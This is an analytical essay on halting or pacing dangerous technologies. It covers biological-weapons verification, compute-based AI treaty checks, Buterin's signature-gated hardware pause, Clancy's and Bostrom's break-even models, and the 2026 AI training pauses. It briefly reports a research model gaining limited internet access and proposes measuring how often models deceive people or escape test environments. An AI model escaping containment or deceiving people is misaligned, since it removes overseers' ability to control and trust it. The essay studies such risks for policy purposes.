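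Biodefence can look like a weapons programme. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, though without a working fuse, assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had created. Officials said the projects were meant to understand the threat, a purpose the Biological Weapons Convention allows. But a foreign government that discovered them would have had good reason to suspect a weapons programme, and American officials would probably have suspected one if they had found the same work in Russia.

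### Whether protection makes people careless

Risk compensation means taking more risks because you feel protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers with better protection drove more dangerously. Later research has mostly found much less risk compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, found in 2003 that seat belt laws saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that drivers became more careless.

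Risk compensation matters less when protection is strong. If a respirator blocks 90 percent of the virus a person would otherwise breathe in, the wearer would have to increase their exposure more than tenfold to end up worse off. A mask that blocks half would lose its benefit if the wearer doubled their exposure. Risk compensation is therefore a better argument against weak protection than against defence in general.

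Institutions may respond to better protection by taking more risk to a greater extent than drivers do, because they do it deliberately. A laboratory builds better containment so that it can work with deadlier germs. Anthropic withheld Mythos for lack of adequate safeguards, then released a model of similar ability once it thought it had them. Such decisions are reasonable if the protection is as good as the institution believes, but any overconfidence increases the danger.

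### Which defensive work is safer

The safest defences work without anyone having to create or identify a new threat. An air filter removes a virus whether or not anybody has studied it, so filter designers never need to make a virus. A filter could help its owner attack others only by protecting the owner from their own weapon, and a government can reduce that worry by letting other countries copy the design.

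| Defensive work | What it has to create or identify | What an attacker could gain from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters, germicidal light and respirators | Nothing dangerous | Very little |
| Sewage monitoring by untargeted sequencing | Nothing beyond what is already spreading | Where the monitors are and what they miss |
| Screening of DNA orders | A list of dangerous sequences | The list |
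| Vaccines against known germs | Usually nothing new, though some tests need live samples | Samples and the skill to handle them |
| Tests of AI's ability to attack | Evidence of abilities the model may already have, or a model retrained to do harm | The model, or methods that work |
| Virus hunting with a public ranking | Viruses likely to cause a pandemic | A choice of weapons |
| Gain-of-function research | A more dangerous germ | The germ, or the knowledge of how to make it |

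Some measures lower on the list are still worth their risks. DNA screening needs a list of dangerous sequences, but suppliers can check orders against an encrypted version. The American government is now relying more on screening. From 13 July 2027, federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the new national rules, according to Harvard Medical School.

For the work at the bottom of the table, funders should ask whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Researchers can often study how antibodies respond to a changed virus by putting its outer protein on a harmless particle that cannot spread. They learn less about how the whole virus would behave, but an accident with the particle could not start a pandemic.

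## Whether a halt can be checked, and the surveillance each approach needs

According to Joy's rule, the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify a halt. A limit on tanks is fairly easy to check because tanks are easy to distinguish from civilian vehicles. A factory growing bacteria for a weapon, however, can look much like one growing them for a vaccine. The rule works well for sites that inspectors can visit, but inspectors also have to know that a site exists. Whether they can find out depends mostly on how much scarce material or equipment the work needs.

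*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in the same way. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has a hidden one.

### Four technologies compared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as potentially enough for one bomb. Its inspectors measure, seal and film the nuclear material that countries declare. Civil and military work overlap more than Joy suggested, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for weapons. But most reactor fuel contains no more than about 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons material contains about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret bomb programme while IAEA inspectors were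 regularly checking its declared material.

Military chemical arsenals need tonnes of material, but many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. One likely reason is that a government would be embarrassed if it accused another member and the inspectors found nothing.

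Biology is the worst case by either standard. A laboratory can grow a large culture from a few cells, using equipment that vaccine makers also use. Defensive research is legal, so an inspector who finds anthrax in a vaccine laboratory still has little evidence that the laboratory is making weapons.

| Activity | What inspectors can observe | Scarce inputs | Legitimate work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
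| Nuclear weapons | Radioactive material, enrichment levels and test explosions | Kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Making fuel for power stations |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles, factories and production records | Some controlled ingredients, in tonnes for a military arsenal | Making pesticides, plastics and medicines |
| Biological weapons | Buildings, equipment, samples and staff | Almost none, once a laboratory has a starting culture | Vaccine production and medical research |
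| Large AI training runs | Data centres, power use and chip sales | Thousands of specialized chips | Running existing AI models for customers |
| Research on better AI methods | Staff, code and experiments | Skilled researchers, for now | Much of ordinary computer science |

### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

After the superpowers dropped inspections from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), its members tried to restore them. They spent six years negotiating a system of declarations, visits and investigations, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not reliably catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk.

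The worry about secrets was real, since six weeks later the *New York Times* revealed the secret American biodefence projects that looked so much like weapons work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves a state's compliance can also make it less secure. The claim that inspections would not work is less convincing. They might well miss a small laboratory, but a programme with 65,000 workers, like the Soviet one, would have been much harder to hide from regular visits.

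American policy may be changing. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, considered this a meaningful shift in rhetoric from a country that had resisted binding verification for decades, and noted that Russia called the proposal "brilliant". The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group is due to report to the treaty's tenth review conference, according to CBW Events. AI could help inspectors compare declarations with satellite images and trade records, but vaccine and weapons laboratories would still look alike.

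### Why large AI training runs are visible, for now

AI developers need data, algorithms and computer chips, and only the chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments could track the chips from the time they are made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests inspecting the factories and documenting every transfer along the supply chain.

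Large AI data centres are also conspicuous. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones using satellite images and building permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. In describing Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. Verification equipment might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one.

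Outside observers learn much less about how people use the computers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported Epoch AI's warnings that many smaller sites could add up to a lot of computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who rents it. A data centre can look the same from orbit whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors need access to the site.

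*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to set limits that those inspectors can measure. The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also require any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a monitored site.

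These numbers will become outdated. Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and would then need no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

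The drafters therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as the use of chips, though research is much harder to check. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing for about half of the innovations in two well-known models, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Monitors could still look for larger experiments, since some ideas can be shown to work only at that scale. They could also watch the people with the skills to advance the field, who may number in the tens of thousands, but this will reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research.

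Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If the danger fell in proportion, c would be between 0.9 and 0.99 in the break-even test. The halt would then do net harm only if secrecy and weaker defences made the remaining danger at least 10 times worse, and possibly 100 times. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it may be too favourable to a halt, because those who continued could include well-funded government teams.

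### How ready the tools are

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread training across many small sites. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because few armed forces would let a rival examine their weapons in detail.

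Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Governments could start on these three soon, but the technical layers need much more research and testing before anyone should trust them against a determined state.

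Several imperfect checks can work well together. If three checks each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, a cheat would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. Checks that depend on people are probably not fully independent, though, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

Detecting a violation is useful only if other countries still have time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause during which countries keep installing chips. The extra computing power lets a country that breaks the agreement advance faster. In Gan's main example, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months once the pause has lasted two years. Deterring a violation therefore takes more and more monitoring. After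 about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, but doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

These dates depend on assumed values for quantities nobody has measured, such as how much each government would gain from cooperating. The mechanism is still a problem for Plan A, which includes a five-year pause. An agreement that also limited the installation of new chips would probably last longer but would cost the chip industry far more.

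### Buterin's hardware pause

Buterin's emergency pause, which would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, would rely on the hardware itself. In *d/acc* he suggests that it could work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted control chip in all new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Once a week, the hardware has to receive digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
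3. The hardware continues to run only if all three have signed.
4. The same signatures work for every machine, so the three bodies cannot keep one owner's machines running without keeping everyone's running.
5. If AI appears close to causing a catastrophe, they stop signing, and the hardware shuts down when its current approval expires.

Inspectors could randomly check that the machines had working control chips. Governments would struggle to exempt their own armed forces. Buterin also expects that people would resist any attempt to extend the system to their laptops because the weekly connection would be annoying.

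Existing hardware is a large gap in the plan. If every new machine had a control chip from now on and the world's computing power doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes, older machines would still provide more than 10 percent of the total for about 20 months and more than 1 percent for about 40. The older machines would still exist after that. The proposal for a superintelligence treaty argues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share, so it calls on governments to find the old ones.

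Requiring three signatures also gives each body a veto, which makes it easy to stop AI systems in an emergency. But a single hacked or bribed body could shut down most of the world's AI, including systems that hospitals and cyber-defenders rely on. The design protects better against a pause that favours one country than against an unnecessary one.

Buterin considers the pause a stopgap because he expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will be possible on a laptop about five years later. His estimate may be a little pessimistic for training. The price of computing falls 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 blog post. Together with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $70,000 in five years, which is still a lot for someone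 with a laptop but which a small company could afford.

### Surveillance is a cost of both approaches

Joy accepted that a halt would reduce privacy, but defence would reduce it too. Kurzweil's protections included computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, which he recognized would be hard to reconcile with privacy. AI companies already monitor their customers to prevent misuse. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI banned a user over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The company decided not to, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada.

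How much surveillance is needed depends heavily on what the authorities have to watch. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip controls to American rules for drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most people hardly notice. The post concedes that Plan A would also ban training new models that anyone can download, and might eventually require a tax on consumer hardware.

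The comparison with Xanax is reasonable for chips, but much less so for a ban on research. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, interviews, lie detectors and sting operations, and warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression. Joy's proposal to limit certain kinds of knowledge would probably need measures like these, because there would often be no rare material to track.

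Defensive measures vary just as much in the surveillance they need. Air filters need none. Sewage monitoring can reveal an outbreak in a city without identifying who is ill, while DNA screening requires suppliers to check their customers. Finding a lone attacker who needs no special equipment is the most intrusive task, because the police would have to watch everyone.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered an extreme case in which someone discovers an easy way for individuals to cause mass destruction. He argued that if even a tiny fraction of people wanted to use it, civilisation would probably not survive without extremely effective policing and stronger global governance. To illustrate such policing, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers would interpret the recordings in real time and alert human officers to anything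 suspicious.

Bostrom was describing a possibility, not recommending that governments build the system now, and he acknowledged that it could support tyranny. If 8 billion people wore the tags and each set off a false alarm only once in a thousand years, the system would still produce about 22,000 false alarms a day.

Buterin cites the scenario in *d/acc* as an extreme example of accepting central control for the sake of safety. He objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". A government able to stop every attacker could also stop its opponents, and nobody else could restrain it. He prefers technology that shares only the information people need. In his imagined 2042 pandemic, thousands of air testers report where the virus is, using cryptography to protect their owners' privacy. This approach suits disease monitoring, but it would not help the police identify a particular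 attacker.

His objection also applies to verifying a halt. The drafters of the superintelligence treaty admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is a long way off, people would be accepting the surveillance to prevent something that might not have happened for decades.

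### Where a halt can be checked

Checks are most reliable for nuclear weapons and large chemical arsenals, though they are not good at finding small hidden stocks of either. Smaller and less conspicuous enrichment plants would make nuclear checks harder.

Nobody can currently verify a broad halt in biology. Narrow bans are more promising, especially where the forbidden thing has no legitimate equivalent. For example, a finished mirror bacterium would be clear evidence of a violation, although much of the work leading up to it could pass for drug research. Universal screening of DNA orders would help governments look for forbidden work, but labs could avoid it by making DNA on benchtop machines that don't screen.

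Large AI training runs fall between these cases. Governments could probably learn to verify a halt on them, but Harack and colleagues expect the work to take five years, and a hundredfold margin in the treaty's thresholds would disappear in about four. Even governments that have not decided whether they want a halt therefore have reason to start the work early. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP has recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

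## What a delay costs and what it buys

Even a halt that inspectors can verify would do net harm if the benefits it held back outweighed the danger it prevented. Joy accepted slower progress in exchange for safety but never estimated how much would be lost. Kurzweil thought the loss would be enormous and took his main examples from medicine.

### Late cures

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that each year of delay in treatments for heart disease led to a million American deaths. This can't be right, because heart disease killed only about 650,000 Americans that year. A 2007 study by Earl Ford and colleagues allows a better estimate. Death rates from coronary heart disease had fallen so far since 1980 that about 340,000 fewer Americans died of it in 2000 than would have died at the old rates. Ford and colleagues attributed nearly half of the difference, about 160,000 deaths, to medical treatment. If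 all those improvements in treatment had arrived a year late, each year's patients would have received the previous year's care, and the extra deaths over the two decades would have added up to roughly 160,000, which is far below Kurzweil's figure but still a large number.

His other example was golden rice, which he wrote that Greenpeace and other opponents had delayed by at least five years while half a million children went blind annually for lack of vitamin A. That figure is the top of the World Health Organization's estimate of 250,000 to 500,000. He also blamed the opponents for too much of the delay. The version announced in 2000 contained too little of the nutrient to do much good, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Opposition and regulation mattered more after that. The Philippines did not approve the rice for commercial growing until 2021, and a court there revoked the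 permit in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India alone had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay.

The delay of golden rice shows the risk of halts that cover too much, but it shouldn't be counted against Joy's proposal, since he thought the rice was probably a good thing. A ban on mirror bacteria delays almost nothing that anyone wants, while a halt to genetic engineering would delay a great many medicines. Some people who favour restraint have personal experience of treatments arriving too late. Amodei, for example, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

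### A year without science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, weighs these costs against the danger by imagining that the world stopped doing science for one year. The pause would postpone a "time of perils" in which small groups can make engineered viruses, but it would also make people slightly poorer and less healthy later.

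A simplified version of Clancy's argument concerns a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. A one-year pause would spare the child one year of danger. Two lives are at stake in that year, because a child who died would never have a child of their own. If d is the yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic, the pause is worth 2d of a lifetime's wellbeing. But science takes decades to improve ordinary lives, so the grandchild bears the loss from the pause. He estimated that the lost year would reduce the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by 0.125 percent through lower income and 0.261 percent through a shorter life. The pause breaks even when 2d equals the sum of these losses, 0.386 percent, or when d is about 0.2 percent.

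His full model covers the whole world and all later generations. Its main inputs are:

- **Income.** A lost year of science eventually makes everyone's income 0.25 percent lower.
- **Health.** Science accounts for about 56 percent of the yearly rise in life expectancy.
- **Time lag.** A discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could spread everywhere within months.
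- **Unpredictability.** Each year there is a 2 percent chance that something such as transformative AI changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide.

With these inputs, the pause breaks even when engineered pandemics add between 0.13 and 0.15 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of death. In a world of 8 billion people, the lower figure equals about 10 million deaths a year on average.

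Clancy took his estimates of the actual danger from a forecasting tournament. The forecasters included superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting short-term events, and 14 biosecurity specialists. The table uses the version of his model that represents health more realistically.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death added by engineered pandemics | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
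| Benefit of $1 spent on science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year | 68 times | 48 times |
| Yearly risk of human extinction from engineered pandemics | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| How much the long-run future must be worth for the pause to pay, in years of the world's present wellbeing | About 19,000 | About 95 |

The pause is a bad idea on either group's forecast unless extinction is counted, in which case the answer depends on which group one believes. The specialists' forecasts then favour the pause for anyone who thinks humanity has more than about a century of life like today's ahead of it, as most people probably do.

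Clancy thought there was a three in four chance that the superforecasters were closer to the truth than the specialists. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of extinction. Those most worried about AI rated an asteroid, a supervolcano or a similar natural disaster as 14 times more likely than the least worried did, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. It is reasonable to be cautious about the specialists for these reasons. But nobody has a track record on extinction, and the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years.

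Clancy also allowed for the possibility that scientists have already published the dangerous discoveries, in which case a pause would have only downsides, and for the possibility that faster science would end the time of perils sooner. He arrived at about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He declined to multiply this by the value of the future because he distrusts models that are so far removed from experience. He acknowledged that someone who did multiply it could conclude that faster science is not worth the risk.

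The model is good evidence against broad relinquishment of science, but it provides little evidence for or against narrow bans, because Clancy considered science on average and named gain-of-function research as a possible exception.

### Whether faster science favours the careful

In an appendix, Clancy argues that permanently faster science could make the world safer. New technologies are expensive at first, so governments and large companies get them years before small groups do. Most people don't want to harm others, so groups that do will tend to be small. Faster science therefore gives large, mostly responsible organisations more tools that their attackers don't yet have.

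Suppose the number of available technologies grows by 3 percent a year and small groups get each one ten years after large organisations do. Large organisations then have 34 percent more technologies (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34), or 63 percent more if growth rises to 5 percent.

The argument assumes that people who wish to do harm are few and poorly funded, which fits Aum Shinrikyo better than the Soviet Union's enormous biological weapons programme. It also assumes that the delay before small groups catch up stays about the same. If growth rose to 5 percent but the delay shrank to five years, the lead would fall to 28 percent, less than before science sped up. AI may shorten the delay, since downloadable models already match the hacking ability of the best closed models within about half a year. A lead in the number of technologies also helps little if attackers need only one that nobody can defend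 against.

### A break-even in lives

Suppose that delaying a technology by one year causes 10 million additional deaths, about a sixth of the deaths in the world each year. That is 0.125 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.8 percent.

The more lives the technology would have saved, the more a delay has to lower the risk to be justified. If the technology would have prevented nearly every death, a year's delay means about 60 million more deaths and has to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points. If it would have saved only 10,000 people, a reduction of about one in a million is enough.

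This leaves out future generations, who could not exist if everyone died, and counting them makes delay much easier to justify. It also leaves out quality of life. A delayed technology might have relieved pain or poverty without saving lives, which makes delay harder to justify.

The calculation also assumes that the delay removes some of the danger. If the delay only postpones the danger, everyone who would have died still dies, but a year later. Suppose the 10 million people lost to the delay would each have lived another 20 years, for a total of 200 million years of life. If the catastrophe was going to happen, postponing it by a year gives 8 billion people one more year each. Postponement therefore breaks even only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 2.5 percent, since 2.5 percent of 8 billion is 200 million. If the delay instead removes some of the danger, and people have 40 years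 left on average, it breaks even by lowering the chance of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points.

### The best time to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the same tradeoff to the question of when to launch a superintelligent AI. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

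His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have about 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence, he supposes, could cure ageing and give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The limit is that high mostly because of the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

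In practice people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and safety work halves it each year, so r is 0.69. The formula gives a delay of about 2.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent. After that, more people would die of ordinary causes during the wait than the extra safety work would save on average.

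| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts risk 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress favours launching early because waiting achieves so little, and very fast progress because the work is soon done.

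These delays are too short because the calculation uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8 percent of people die each year, because the risk of dying is concentrated late in life. With the actual rate, the best delay in the worked example is about 4.3 years instead of 2.6.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the pace of safety work can change. He expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to study, followed by diminishing returns. It is then often best to develop the capability quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But competition would also be fiercest at that stage. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is currently a few months ahead, so it could not pause for longer on its own without being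 overtaken.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier and simpler analysis, also found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. Binder worried that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept even more risk, so safer techniques might just encourage them to launch sooner.

The most basic objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it gives no weight to future generations. He had argued in a 2003 paper that if those generations count, even very long delays could be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said that, all things considered, he would not endorse the narrower view that leaves them out, but he thought it could be one part of a better view. A critic there predicted that people would still cite the paper in support of speeding up. The Swedish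 mathematician Olle Häggström read it as a case for acceleration, a position he called "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. He was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. In the simplest model, a deal that killed 97 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years of life would do about as well as leaving everyone alone, yet hardly anyone would think it fair. Bostrom's later models partly address this by giving less value to extra years in an already long life. This lengthens the best delay somewhat, while giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor shortens it.

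Bostrom doesn't treat the results as a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because whenever a launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer.

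### What the pauses of 2026 bought

Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work, and Amodei also expects an extra year or two to help a great deal. Neither supports this with a calculation, and the pauses so far have been much shorter.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access. This improvement in containment coincided with the second pause, but it's hard to tell how much longer the improvement would have taken without the pause.

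Anthropic delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks. Lifland reported in December that the AI Futures Project's modelling estimated this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continued. At that rate, a developer would have to hold back training for two or three weeks to gain one day. A longer delay might gain more time per week, since researchers would eventually run short of useful work that didn't need a new model.

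The project also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, as in Anthropic's trial | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as in Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

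These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even under these generous assumptions, the longer wait gains much less than Amodei's year or two before AI research is fully automated.

Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 50. After the 14-day offer, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The AI Futures Project proposes a far longer delay, with no superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and each year of delay led to 10 million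 deaths, the plan would lead to 100 million deaths. To save more lives than it lost on average, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. The number of deaths might be lower because existing AI would remain in use. Semafor's *View* argued that current systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped.

A small delay also needs only a small reduction in risk to be worthwhile. If a year's delay means 10 million more deaths, two and a half days mean about 70,000, so Anthropic's delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.001 percentage points. The research done by the staff it moved to safety work could also matter more than the days gained. A short pause in which researchers fix a serious flaw can be worth more than a long one in which they mostly prepare the next model.

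Rivals that keep working can cancel much of the benefit of a delay. If the leading company pauses for six weeks and its closest competitor does not, the competitor may develop dangerous capabilities almost as soon as the leader would have, with less safety work done. American limits on stem cell funding had a similar weakness, because other funders and countries took up much of the research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which AI company employees asked for tools to slow automated research, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

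The largest unknown is how quickly safety work reduces the risk, which is the rate r in Bostrom's formula. With a starting risk of 20 percent, raising the yearly reduction from 10 to 50 percent lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. Researchers cannot measure the chance of extinction directly, but companies could publish how often their models deceive people or break out of test environments, using the same tests before and after each pause. If those rates fell quickly while capabilities stayed the same, the case for a longer pause would be much stronger.
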